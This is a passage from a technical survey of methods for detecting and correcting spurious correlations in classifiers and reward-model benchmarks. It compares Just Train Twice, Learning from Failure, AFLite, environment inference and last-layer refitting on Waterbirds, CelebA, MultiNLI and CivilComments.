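Most of these features have little to do with whether an answer is good, but a reward model could score well on parts of the benchmark by using them. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any reward models, so the table describes only the benchmark, not how models behave on it. The direction of the correlations also varies. In Focus, a reward model that had learned annotators' usual preference for longer answers would choose the wrong answer.

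The apologies are harder to classify as spurious. The strongest association in the Safety part combined a request for personal information with a phrase of refusal, and every such answer in the validation data was the preferred one. Refusing is often the correct reply to such a request, so the phrase may be part of what makes the answer good. A reward model should still not favour an apology that precedes a harmful answer or replaces a harmless answer.

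In the part that checks whether answers follow precise instructions, none of the 95 proposed features passed the statistical tests. This part may have no shortcuts, or it may have shortcuts that can't be written in a line of code. Ravuru and Srivastava say that their method can't detect biases of topic and style that code can't express, so it could easily miss a flattering tone, for example.

### Repairing one shortcut when there are several

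Correcting for the shortcuts that annotators find can make a model rely more on the ones they miss. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li et al., 2023) shows this with UrbanCars, a dataset of images of urban and country cars with two spurious features, the background and an object that appears with the car. Reducing a model's reliance on one can increase its reliance on the other.

A linear model shows how this can happen. Let the label be 1 or −1, and let one core feature and two spurious features each equal the label plus independent noise with variance 1. A least-squares regression gives each feature a weight of ¼. If a developer balances the data so that the first spurious feature no longer predicts the label, its weight falls to zero and the other two weights rise to ⅓. The table shows the accuracy of both models.

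| Test examples | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Both spurious features follow the label | 96% | 92% |
| Only the first is reversed | 72% | 92% |
| Only the second is reversed | 72% | 50% |
| Both are reversed | 28% | 50% |

The repair works for its intended shortcut. But when the second shortcut is misleading, the model can no longer use the first to compensate, and accuracy falls to chance. A developer who tests only the first shortcut would see a 20-point improvement and miss the drop.

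*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a more hopeful result from training on many shortcuts at once. The researchers started from a model's errors rather than from shortcuts they already suspected. GPT-4o had wrongly answered 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images, and they asked it which spurious features might have caused these errors. Human reviewers accepted only 194 of the 1,717 resulting candidates. For each of these, the researchers generated ten images with the suspected feature and ten without, and kept the 124 cases where at least one of three models scored at least 30 points lower with the feature present. In one case, a model answered that a person on foot carrying ski poles was skiing.

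On the 124 real images, the best of the 15 models that the researchers tested in 2025 answered 37.9% correctly, compared with 40.7% for guessing. Scores were low partly because the set contains only images that GPT-4o had failed on. Starting from a model's errors can uncover shortcuts that nobody suspected, but it can't find shortcuts that give correct answers on the source data.

The researchers then fine-tuned two open models on 80% of the shortcuts, including those used for validation, and tested them on the other 20%. The first two columns of results show accuracy on real images with unseen shortcuts, and the last two show accuracy on ordinary images.

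| Fine-tuned on | Llama 3.2, unseen shortcuts | Qwen2.5-VL, unseen shortcuts | Llama 3.2, ordinary | Qwen2.5-VL, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6% | 35.2% | 73.4% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary images | 48.8% | 34.4% | 71.2% | 79.8% |
| Real images with shortcuts | 59.2% | 45.6% | 66.5% | 81.4% |
| Generated images with shortcuts | 80.0% | 78.4% | 56.8% | 67.2% |
| Generated and ordinary images | 71.2% | 64.8% | 64.7% | 74.5% |

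Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of ignoring a dominant cue and attending to the whole scene. The size of the gain on unseen shortcuts supports this, but the loss on ordinary images suggests another explanation, that the models simply learned to avoid the most obvious answer. That answer is wrong in every shortcut example but usually right for ordinary images, so avoiding it would improve results on new shortcut examples and worsen them on ordinary images. Fine-tuning on the matching generated images without the spurious feature would help distinguish the two explanations.

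Prompting models to describe possible spurious features and then answer without relying on them had a smaller effect but did less harm to accuracy on ordinary images. The prompt did not name any particular shortcut. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the real images from 16.1% to 41.9% and lowered its accuracy on ordinary images by two points. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 37.9% to 51.6% on the real images and improved slightly on ordinary ones.

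The results of Li and Yang are compatible. A repair aimed at one feature doesn't train a model to rely less on the others, but training on dozens of different shortcuts might. The models also differed, since Yang and colleagues started from large pretrained models that already answered most ordinary questions correctly. The result on UrbanCars is probably the better guide for a classifier with two or three shortcuts in its training data.

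### Which methods can reach which shortcuts

No study has compared all five kinds of annotation on all of these shortcuts, so some entries in the table are inferences from how the methods work.

| Shortcut | Label the feature | Judge learned features | Mark the evidence | Rewrite examples | Explain by missing causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible and suspected, such as a hospital tag | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes in text, hard in images | Possibly |
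| Visible but unsuspected, such as "to" in SNLI | No | Only if the display shows it and the viewer recognises it | Yes, if it lies outside the evidence | Yes, if editors leave it unchanged | Only if it occurs to someone |
| Too faint to see, such as scanner noise | Only from records | Rarely | Only outside the marked region | No | Possibly, by guessing the source |
| On the evidence itself, such as a colour tint or sarcastic tone | Yes, once named | Only if the model represents it separately | No | Yes in text, hard in images | Possibly |
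| Dependent on context, such as "boring" | Yes, but may remove useful information | People may disagree | No, because people mark it as evidence | Rarely, because editors change it | Possibly, by naming the type of product |
| A writer's habits | Yes, by recording the writer | Sometimes | Partly | Partly, and editors may add new habits | Unlikely |
| Length and formatting in preference data | Yes, by counting | Possibly | No, because they belong to the whole answer | Yes, by changing length but not content | Possibly |

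## How automatic methods guess which examples carry the shortcut

Every kind of annotation adds information that the labels leave out. Automatic methods replace that information with an assumption about training, usually that a network learns the shortcut first. If so, the examples it still gets wrong early in training are probably the ones where the shortcut fails.

### Evidence that shortcuts come first

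In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) trained networks on images of coloured digits, 99% of which had a colour that matched the digit. A network trained to recognise the digit scored 50.3% on test images where colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% after training without the correlation. When the network was instead trained to recognise the colour, with the digit as the spurious feature, the correlation barely lowered its score (99.97% compared with 100%). In these tests, a spurious feature became a shortcut only if it was easier to learn than the core feature.

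The training losses also differed. When colour was the shortcut, the loss on images that followed the correlation soon fell almost to zero, while the loss on the exceptions rose at first and started to fall only later. When the digit was the spurious feature, the two losses were nearly identical.

### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues turned this pattern into a short algorithm in *Just Train Twice*:

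1. Train a network in the standard way for T passes through the data.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies (the error set).
3. Make a new dataset with λ copies of each example in the error set and one copy of every other example.
4. Train a second network on this dataset in the standard way.

The number of training passes, T, can't be too large, because a network that has memorised the whole training set makes no errors on it, which leaves the error set empty. The best settings were 60 passes and 100 copies of each error-set example on Waterbirds, one pass and 50 copies on CelebA, and two passes and six copies on MultiNLI.

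The next table shows the calculation for Waterbirds with 100 copies of each misclassified photograph. The error rates are assumptions, chosen so that the makeup of the error set is about what Liu and colleagues report. For example, the first network misclassifies 49 of the 56 photographs of waterbirds on land, so the group's new weight is 49 × 100 + 7 = 4,907.

| Group | Photographs | Assumed error rate | In the error set | New weight | Share before | Share after |
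|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.1% | 3 | 3,795 | 73% | 13% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 37% | 68 | 6,916 | 4% | 23% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 87.5% | 49 | 4,907 | 1% | 16% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 13% | 137 | 14,620 | 22% | 48% |

A classifier that uses only the background is right on 95% of the original training set but only 61% of the new one. Always answering "waterbird" would do better (65%), because waterbirds now have more weight than landbirds on both backgrounds.

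More than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, where the shortcut gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues think the first network misses them because only 23% of the training photographs show waterbirds. Removing these photographs from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, though the researchers did not retune the number of copies. Accuracy may have dropped because the second network learned the shortcut in reverse. Based on the figures in the table, without the extra copies, waterbirds on water would have a weight of only 1,057, and landbirds would have 87% of the weight on water backgrounds.

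The choice of individual photographs matters much less. When the researchers replaced each photograph in the error set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy was still 86%.

The error set is less informative on the text datasets. On MultiNLI, neutral pairs with a negation word had the lowest accuracy of any group, but they made up only 2.2% of the error set, compared with 1.0% of the training data. On CivilComments, toxic comments were about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, whichever identity they mentioned. The method therefore mostly rebalanced toxic and non-toxic comments, which a developer can do with the toxicity labels alone.

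Keeping the error set fixed also matters. Updating it every 10 passes during the second round of training gave a worst-group accuracy of 77.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 88.6% when it was updated every 50 passes. This may be because once the second network learns the exceptions, they lose their extra weight at the next update, and the network starts relying on the shortcut again.

The method still needs some human labelling, because Liu and colleagues chose T and λ by worst-group accuracy on held-out data with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. However, 119 labelled photographs were enough to reach 86.9% on Waterbirds, while half as many gave 76.0%.

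### Training a biased network on purpose

In Learning from Failure, Nam and colleagues train both networks at the same time and give every example its own weight. They try to make the first network as biased as possible. If p is the probability that it gives to the correct label, its loss is

(1 − p^q) / q,

where q is between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is p^q times the gradient of the ordinary loss. If q is 0.5, an example with p = 0.81 gets a factor of 0.9, and one with p = 0.04 gets 0.2. The first network therefore learns mostly from examples that it already finds easy, which strengthens its early preference for the shortcut.

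The second network uses the ordinary loss, with each example weighted by

ℓ_B / (ℓ_B + ℓ_D),

where ℓ_B is the biased network's loss and ℓ_D is the second network's own loss. Suppose these are 3.0 and 1.0 for a waterbird on land, and 0.05 and 0.45 for a waterbird on water. The weights are then 0.75 and 0.10. Unlike the error set in Just Train Twice, these weights change throughout training.

### Reconstructing the environments

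Methods that look for stable features need to know which environment each example came from, but often nobody has recorded it. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, try to reconstruct a useful division:

1. Train a reference network in the standard way.
2. Give each training example a probability of belonging to environment 1 or 2. Adjust these probabilities so that the relation between the reference network's output and the label differs as much as possible between the environments.
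3. Train a new network on the two environments with group DRO or with a method that penalises unstable features.

If the reference network uses only the background, the most extreme division puts every Waterbirds photograph with a matching background in one environment and every photograph with a mismatched background in the other. Water then always indicates a waterbird in the first environment and never does in the second, so a method that looks for stable features has to stop using the background. In the experiment, most of the mismatched photographs ended up in the same environment. The method worked better with a reference network that had not finished training, which fits the assumption that networks learn the background first.

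Dividing the data this way can be more useful than using its original environments. The two original environments in CMNIST, a dataset of coloured digits, differ only slightly, with colour matching the label 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Training with them gave 65.5% test accuracy, while training with the inferred environments gave 68.4%. The highest possible accuracy was 75%, because the dataset's makers had flipped a quarter of the labels.

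### Removing the easy examples

AFLite discards examples that are too easy, instead of giving hard ones more weight. Sakaguchi and colleagues introduced it in 2020, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, studied it in detail. It works as follows:

1. Train a network on a small part of the data, set that part aside, and use the network to turn the remaining examples into lists of features.
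2. Split these examples at random many times. Each time, train a linear classifier on one part and let it predict the labels of the rest.
3. Score each example by how often these predictions are right.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, then repeat from step 2 until the dataset reaches a chosen size or too few examples score above a threshold.

Gururangan and colleagues had pointed out that deleting easy examples can reverse a clue such as "no". Repeating the removal addresses this problem because the next round's classifiers can learn the reversed clue. The examples that follow it then become easy and are candidates for removal.

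On SNLI, the filter kept 182,000 of about 550,000 training examples. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the full set, the filtered set and a random subset of the same size as the filtered set, then tested each model on the HANS pairs that are not entailments. The three columns of results show three kinds of misleading overlap between the sentences in a pair.

| Training data | Same words | Hypothesis copies a run of words | Hypothesis copies a whole phrase or clause |
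|---|---|---|---|
| Full SNLI | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Random third | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| Filtered third | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

The filtered data did best on all three, but a model that had just become less likely to answer "entailment" would also improve on these pairs. On seven other tests of reasoning and robustness, the filtered and full sets differed by less than three points, and the full set did better on three of the tests.

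The filter also can't distinguish an example that is easy because of a shortcut from one that is easy because its core feature is clear. In ImageNet, it tended to keep unusual pictures, such as a butterfly's cocoon, over typical ones. This makes the dataset more varied, but a typical photograph of a butterfly doesn't necessarily contain a shortcut.

### Newer signals

Several recent methods look for something other than early mistakes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, use the position of examples in a trained network's feature space. They calculate the average position of each class and look for examples that lie closer to another class's average than to their own. A waterbird on land may lie closer to the average landbird, for instance, because most landbirds share its background. The method has four steps:

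1. Divide each class into examples that are closest to their own average and examples that are not.
2. Take the midpoint between the averages of the two parts, which gives both parts equal weight however many examples they contain.
3. Learn a simple rescaling of the features that moves all examples of a class towards this midpoint. This shrinks features that vary within the class, such as the background.
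4. Retrain the classifier on the rescaled features.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) uses a signal related to memorisation, the extent to which a network has to learn an example individually. The method adds up each example's loss over all passes through the data, which takes less compute than measuring memorisation directly. A single total would mix up two kinds of difficulty, since a clearly visible gull can have a high loss just because it stands in a forest. Fazla and Hashemi therefore train two networks and calculate a total for each.

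The first network gives more weight to the examples with the lowest loss, as in Learning from Failure, so that it learns the shortcut. The second network trains with the logarithms of the first network's probabilities added to its own outputs. Suppose the first network gives a waterbird on land a 5% chance of being a waterbird. The second network then starts with a disadvantage of log(0.95/0.05) = 2.9, which it can overcome only by recognising the bird. The two networks provide estimates of how hard the background and the bird are to learn, and the researchers use these estimates to select a small training set. Standard training on 10% of Waterbirds, selected this way, improved worst-group accuracy by 11.3% over standard training on the full set.

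Mulchandani and Kim (2025), cited by Fazla and Hashemi, prune hard examples to deal with weak shortcuts. They found that a few examples with a simple spurious feature and a complicated core feature can make a model rely mostly on the spurious feature. One such example might be a photo of a gull half hidden by waves, where the water is much easier to learn than the bird.

Zheng, Ye and Zhang, in *ShortcutProbe* (presented at the IJCAI conference in 2025), look for the shortcut itself inside a trained network. They take held-out examples on which the network is confident and compare those it correctly assigns to a class with those it wrongly assigns to the same class. If it labels both gulls on water and sparrows on water as waterbirds, the two sets have water in common. The method learns a small set of directions in the network's feature space that are enough, on their own, to produce the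 shared prediction. It then refits the last layer to minimise

λ × (loss on the examples) / (loss on their shortcut directions alone).

This ratio falls when the classifier gets the examples right and also when it can no longer predict the label from the shortcut directions. Nobody has to name the shortcut, so the method could in principle find one that people can't see. But some mistakes don't come from a shortcut. If the network confuses a landbird with a gull because their bodies look alike, the shared direction may represent body shape, and refitting would weaken a core feature.

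### When the core feature is the easier one

Methods that treat the first thing a network learns as the shortcut can discard the core feature if the network learns that first. Creager and colleagues showed this by changing the share of wrong labels in the coloured digits, where colour matched the label 85% of the time on average. With more than 20% of labels wrong, colour predicted the label better than shape did, and environment inference worked well. With fewer than 10% wrong, shape was the better predictor, so the reference network learned shape and the method performed badly, although standard training did well. When they supplied a reference that used only colour, the method worked at every share of wrong labels they tested.

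A developer who sees only the training data may not know which case applies, and checking worst-group accuracy would require group labels.

### When the shortcut is weak

A weak shortcut may leave too faint a trace. The theory in *Let Samples Speak* uses a core feature of size 1 and a spurious feature of size B, which follows the label in a share ρ of the examples. The exceptions lie closer to the other class's average only if

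B² (2ρ − 1) > 1.

B² has to exceed 1.11 if 95% of examples follow the correlation, and 5 if only 60% do. Below this threshold, the method detects no exceptions and leaves the class out of the correction. Fazla and Hashemi derive a condition of the same form. For a network to learn the spurious feature first, the strength of that feature multiplied by 2ρ − 1 must exceed the strength of the core feature.

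The study by Mulchandani and Kim suggests that a shortcut below the threshold can still do harm. Just Train Twice might even strengthen such a shortcut. If the first network has not yet learned that water indicates a waterbird, it may misclassify the half-hidden gull, and the second network would then train on 100 copies of a picture that teaches the shortcut.

Removing such examples after training may not remove the shortcut from the network. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) describes networks that had learned a spurious pattern from a few examples. The researchers deleted those examples and trained the networks for another 70 passes through the data, as many as in the original training. On all three datasets, the networks relied on the pattern about as much as before. A developer who prunes the data should therefore probably train a new network.

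### When the labels are wrong

Networks also learn mislabelled examples late, so a method that looks for early mistakes will collect them along with the informative exceptions. Suppose 2% of the Waterbirds labels were wrong. About 70 landbirds on land would then have the label "waterbird". The first network would probably classify them as landbirds, so they would count as mistakes and join about 48 real waterbirds on land in the error set. Nearly 60% of the apparent "waterbirds on land" in the error set would be landbirds, each copied 100 times.

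Filtering out easy examples can also concentrate labelling errors. If AFLite cut a dataset with 2% wrong labels to a third of its size and kept all the mislabelled examples, their share would rise to 6%.

Researchers who want to clean up datasets often do the opposite and remove the hardest examples. *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (2025) combines difficulty with how much the network's predictions vary during training. Predictions for mislabelled examples tended to vary less than those for other hard examples. In a test on data with wrong labels, nearly all of the first 10% of examples the method removed were mislabelled. Low variation might help to separate wrong labels from exceptions to a shortcut. But a network can get an exception to a strong shortcut wrong consistently for many training passes, so the method could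 delete the examples needed for debiasing.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

The labels alone often can't identify the core feature, and *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proved that pooling data from several environments doesn't solve this. Its example again uses coloured digits, with shape as the core feature in one version of the dataset and colour in the other. The table shows how often each feature matches the label.

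| Core feature | Feature | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Shape | Colour | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Colour | Shape | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Colour | Colour | 85% | 85% | 85% |

We need environment labels to see which feature is stable, because the two versions are identical without them. In each version, shape and colour both match the label in 63.75% of images, only shape matches in 11.25%, only colour in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. As in the chest X-ray example, an algorithm that receives only images and labels can't tell the versions apart. By the theorem, the same problem arises with any pooled dataset, since another process with different stable features could have produced the same data.

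Lin and colleagues trained networks on both versions and tested them on images where the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time:

| Method | Shape is core | Colour is core |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant Risk Minimization, true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Only the method with the true environment labels did well on both versions. In both, environment inference discarded colour, while Learning from Failure relied mostly on it.

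Automatic methods can still work in practice despite the theorem. Backgrounds are easier to learn than birds in many photographs, and a method that assumes this can succeed on them, but the training data can't confirm the assumption.

Lin and colleagues suggest adding information that is often easy to obtain, such as the time or place of each observation. Their method divides the examples into environments using only this information, and chooses the division that makes unstable features easiest to detect. It works only if the added information is related to how the spurious correlation varies. They list human annotations of unmeasured variables, like those Srivastava and colleagues collected, as another possible source of this information.

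### Poisoned examples

Some hard examples may come from data poisoning, in which an attacker inserts training examples that teach a model unwanted behaviour. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that methods such as Just Train Twice can't distinguish these examples from a legitimate minority group, because both are hard for a network to learn. On Waterbirds, the first network flagged at least 98% of the poisoned examples and about 95% of waterbirds on land. Giving the flagged examples extra weight raised the attacks' success rate, in some cases from almost zero to over 97%. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, the loss on an example isn't enough to tell whether it is poisoned or belongs to a minority group.

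Many defences against poisoning remove outliers from the training data, including much of the minority group. In one test on CelebA, this lowered worst-group accuracy from 55% to 41%.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tried combining a poisoning defence with a debiasing method, but this did not resolve the conflict between them. A strict defence removed too many minority examples for debiasing to work, and a lenient one left enough poisoned examples for debiasing to amplify. They suggest that a small set of trusted examples, balanced across the groups, might help a defence tell minority examples from poisoned ones. Whoever assembles that set would have to know the groups, and they warn that collecting enough minority examples and keeping out poisoned ones could both be difficult.

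## Human and automatic debiasing compared on the same tests

Worst-group accuracy for the same method can differ by ten points or more between papers, so a fair comparison needs methods run under the same rules. Park and colleagues list results for many methods on the four standard datasets, with most of the results taken from *Change is Hard*, a 2023 benchmark by Yang, Zhang and colleagues. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues ran several of the same methods without any group labels in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026). Both papers use a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet for photographs and BERT for text, with the usual training, validation and test sets.

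The table gives worst-group accuracy. "Selection" means choosing a method's settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on labelled held-out examples.

| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues' penalty | Training and selection | 91.2% | 91.4% | 76.8% | 74.0% |
| Group DRO | Training and selection | 78.6% | 89.0% | 76.0% | 70.6% |
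| Deep Feature Reweighting | Refitting and selection | 91.0% | 90.4% | 68.5% | 69.6% |
| Just Train Twice | Selection only | 72.0% | 70.0% | 69.1% | 64.3% |
| Learning from Failure | Selection only | 75.2% | 53.0% | 63.6% | 51.0% |
| Standard training | Selection only | 69.1% | 62.6% | 66.8% | 63.7% |
| Gourabathina and colleagues' correction | None | 90.1% | 82.8% | 69.7% | 71.6% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting, without groups | None | 89.0% | 73.7% | 63.8% | 64.4% |
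| Just Train Twice | None | 71.2% | 48.3% | 65.1% | 51.0% |
| Standard training | None | 69.1% | 57.6% | 66.4% | 63.2% |

The best result without group labels is about 1 point lower than the best with them on Waterbirds and 2 points lower on CivilComments, but 9 points lower on CelebA and 7 on MultiNLI. The paper's own method leads in both settings, and its designers had more reason to tune it well than to tune the others.

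Gourabathina and colleagues start with a network trained in the standard way and learn a correction to its output. They weight each training example in proportion to exp(γ(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network assigns to the example's correct label. With γ = 5, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 55 times as much as one with p = 0.9. The method finds the few directions in the network's feature space along which the weighted examples vary most, and the correction can use only those directions. When they refitted the whole last layer instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 90.1% to 82.0%.

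### Group labels hidden in model selection

Park and colleagues list Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure as needing group labels for the held-out set, although papers often describe both methods as needing no group labels. In their own comparison, they chose every final model by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels, and they did this even for the models from standard training. For example, a developer who trains twenty versions of a classifier and keeps the one that does best on waterbirds on land has to know which held-out photographs show waterbirds on land.

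Without those labels, a developer can choose a model by worst-class accuracy, which is its accuracy on the class it predicts worst. Gourabathina and colleagues did this in the lower part of the table. Just Train Twice then lost 22 points on CelebA and 13 on CivilComments, and did worse than standard training on every dataset except Waterbirds. Their own method was less sensitive to how the model was chosen. With selection by worst-group accuracy, it scored 90.7% on Waterbirds, 85.0% on CelebA, 69.6% on MultiNLI and 72.9% on CivilComments, at most about two points more than with selection by worst-class accuracy.

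The number of hidden labels can be small. Just Train Twice needed only 119 labelled photographs on Waterbirds, but someone had to suspect that the background was a spurious cue before labelling any of them.

### Refitting with class labels only

Class labels, which every labelled dataset already has, can replace much of the information in group labels. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, refitted the last layer on held-out data as in Deep Feature Reweighting, but balanced the classes instead of the groups. On CelebA, for example, blond and non-blond people got equal weight, whatever their gender. Averaged over the four datasets, class balancing reached 94% of the worst-group accuracy of Deep Feature Reweighting, compared with 76% without it.

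The next table shows why the benefit varies. The first two columns of figures give the share of the held-out data that belongs to one rare group, calculated from the group counts. The other columns give worst-group accuracy after refitting.

| Dataset and rare group | Share before balancing | Share after class balancing | No balancing | Class balancing | Group balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
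| Waterbirds: waterbirds on land | 11% | 25% | 88.0% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| CelebA: blond men | 0.9% | 3.0% | 41.9% | 73.7% | 87.0% |
| CivilComments: toxic, mentions an identity | 6.5% | 29% | 57.6% | 80.4% | 81.8% |
| MultiNLI: entailment with a negation word | 0.7% | 0.7% | 64.6% | 64.7% | 70.8% |

Only 11% of the comments in CivilComments are toxic, but more than half of those mention an identity. Giving toxic comments more weight therefore provides nearly all the benefit of using group labels. The classes in MultiNLI are already equal in size, so balancing them changes nothing.

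Waterbirds shouldn't really count as a success without group labels, because its held-out set already has equal numbers of each background within each class. Without it, the averages are 91% and 70%. Some of the remaining benefit doesn't require refitting, because class-balanced standard training reaches 85% of Deep Feature Reweighting's performance over the four datasets.

The CelebA result is more surprising, since blond men still had only 3% of the weight. To study this, LaBonte and colleagues varied the number of worst-group examples while keeping the total fixed. A fully balanced CelebA set had 92 photographs from each group. With only 25% of those blond men, the set had 23 blond men and 161 blond women. Across the four datasets, the first 25% of the worst-group examples produced on average 67% of the improvement over standard training.

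A small example shows how the first few exceptions can matter most. Let the label y be 1 or −1, and give the last layer two features:

- a core feature equal to y + noise with variance ¼
- a spurious feature that equals y except in a share e of the examples, where it equals −y

If k = 1 − 2e, a least-squares regression gives the core feature the weight (1 − k²)/(1.25 − k²) and the spurious feature the weight 0.25k/(1.25 − k²).

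| Share of exceptions, e | Weight on core feature | Weight on spurious feature | Accuracy on exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.43 | 0.51 | 36% |
| 12.5% | 0.64 | 0.27 | 87% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.13 | 95% |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0 | 98% |

The core feature is already good enough to classify the exceptions, so the regression only has to reduce the spurious feature's weight until the core feature usually outweighs it. This depends on the network having learned a good core feature, which is why pretraining matters so much for last-layer methods.

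LaBonte and colleagues also tried refitting the last layer without a separate held-out set or any group labels. They trained the network on 95% of the data and refitted the last layer on the other 5%, with class balancing in both stages. Compared with class-balanced training on all the data, this raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17% on every dataset except MultiNLI, where accuracy fell. They don't have an explanation for the gains, which can't come from better-balanced data because both parts are equally unbalanced. Memorisation might explain them, since the network has not yet fitted the rare examples in the 5%.

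### Asking for labels where two models disagree

To improve the results on CelebA and MultiNLI, LaBonte and colleagues looked for held-out examples on which the trained network's predictions differed most from those of an earlier version of the network. They requested class labels for only these examples, sometimes as few as 20, and adjusted the last layer on them. Worst-group accuracy was 93.0% on Waterbirds, 83.9% on CelebA, 79.1% on CivilComments and 70.7% on MultiNLI.

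Choosing examples on which two versions of a model disagree has an advantage over choosing those misclassified early in training, because it doesn't assume which version relies more on the shortcut. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy fell as training went on, contrary to what Just Train Twice assumes, and choosing misclassified examples gave a worst-group accuracy of only 62.7%.

Random examples did nearly as well on three of the datasets, scoring 91.1% on Waterbirds, 80.2% on CelebA and 80.5% on CivilComments. On MultiNLI they scored 65.0%, so the choice of examples seems to have mattered most there.

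The method also used group labels for selection. LaBonte and colleagues found that 1% of these labels, or about 100 photographs on CelebA, was enough. When Gourabathina and colleagues ran the method without any group labels, it scored 43.6% on CelebA and 20.9% on MultiNLI, well below standard training. Either those few labels are very important or the two implementations differ in some other way.

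### The evidential method

In 2025, a method without group labels reported a better result on MultiNLI than Deep Feature Reweighting. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, train a last layer to produce an amount of evidence eₖ ≥ 0 for each of K classes, instead of probabilities alone. The probability of class k and the uncertainty u are

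pₖ = (eₖ + 1) / S and u = K / S, where S = Σ (eₖ + 1).

With two classes and evidence of 8 and 0, the first class has a probability of 0.9 and the uncertainty u is 0.2. With evidence of 1 and 0, both values are 0.67. The method then refits the last layer on class-balanced held-out data, giving correctly classified examples a weight of 1 and misclassified ones a weight of u.

The formula gives a misclassified example no more weight than a correct one, because S is at least K and so u can't exceed 1, although Ye and colleagues describe it as giving misclassified examples more weight. It mainly reduces the influence of confident mistakes. This might help if many of them are labelling errors, but it could also reduce the weight of the exceptions to a strong shortcut.

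They chose the final model by worst-class accuracy. The table compares their worst-group results with the figures they list for Deep Feature Reweighting and with a later run by Gourabathina and colleagues.

| Dataset | Evidential method, as reported | Deep Feature Reweighting, as listed | Evidential method, later run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 92.2% | 92.9% | 78.9% |
| CelebA | 84.4% | 88.3% | 65.7% |
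| MultiNLI | 74.5% | 70.8% | 65.6% |
| CivilComments | 80.2% | 81.8% | 48.4% |

The evidential method's win on MultiNLI depends on the baseline. The 70.8% baseline matches LaBonte and colleagues' reimplementation, but Kirichenko and colleagues originally reported 74.7%. Ye and colleagues did use the original figures for the two photograph datasets. The evidential method is about equal to the original MultiNLI figure, which would still be impressive for a method that doesn't use group labels.

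The later run casts more doubt on the result. Different held-out data or settings could account for some of the gap, and the two CivilComments figures may be based on different group definitions. Until someone explains the gap, the evidence that this method matches group labels is weak.

### When people name only some of the groups

People who rely on full group labels assume they have thought of every relevant feature. Gourabathina and colleagues tested methods with labels for only some of these features. On CivilComments, they gave each method labels for one identity but measured worst-group accuracy across all identities. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, they gave labels for either race or gender and tested on combinations of the two. Group DRO used the labels for training, and Deep Feature Reweighting used them for refitting. The evidential method and their own correction used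 the labels only for selection.

| Dataset and known feature | Standard training | Group DRO | Deep Feature Reweighting | Evidential method | Their correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments, "Black" | 48.0% | 66.7% | 66.5% | 62.1% | 66.1% |
| CivilComments, "LGBTQ" | 48.0% | 62.9% | 64.0% | 63.7% | 66.8% |
| CivilComments, "Muslim" | 48.0% | 63.3% | 64.1% | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| CheXpert, race | 41.7% | 69.6% | 63.9% | 75.8% | 73.4% |
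| CheXpert, gender | 41.7% | 70.0% | 63.4% | 75.6% | 73.3% |

Training with incomplete labels still worked much better than standard training. One likely reason is that models tend to treat each identity as a sign of toxicity, so teaching a model not to do this with one identity also helps with the others. But group DRO lost most of its advantage over the two methods that use labels only for selection, and on CheXpert it did worse than both. Its results there also varied by more than seven points between runs.

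Gourabathina and colleagues prove that leaving a group out of group DRO can be harmful. For at least one group, omitting it means that either standard training would have served the remaining groups just as well, or some group DRO solution does worse on the omitted group than standard training does. The proof doesn't show which group this is or how large the harm would be.

### Labels, time, computation and knowledge

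In the study by Xuan and colleagues, crowd workers took four to five seconds to label a Waterbirds background or judge a heatmap. The CelebA times in the table are calculated at 4.5 seconds per photograph, with one worker for each and no checking, so they are rough minimums.

| Method | Answers needed on CelebA | Worker time | Extra computation | What someone must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 162,770 group labels | 203 hours | About 40% more per training step | The suspected feature |
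| Deep Feature Reweighting | 19,867 group labels | 25 hours | Refitting one layer | The suspected feature |
| Predicting groups from a small sample | 993 group labels | 75 minutes | Training a second network | The suspected feature |
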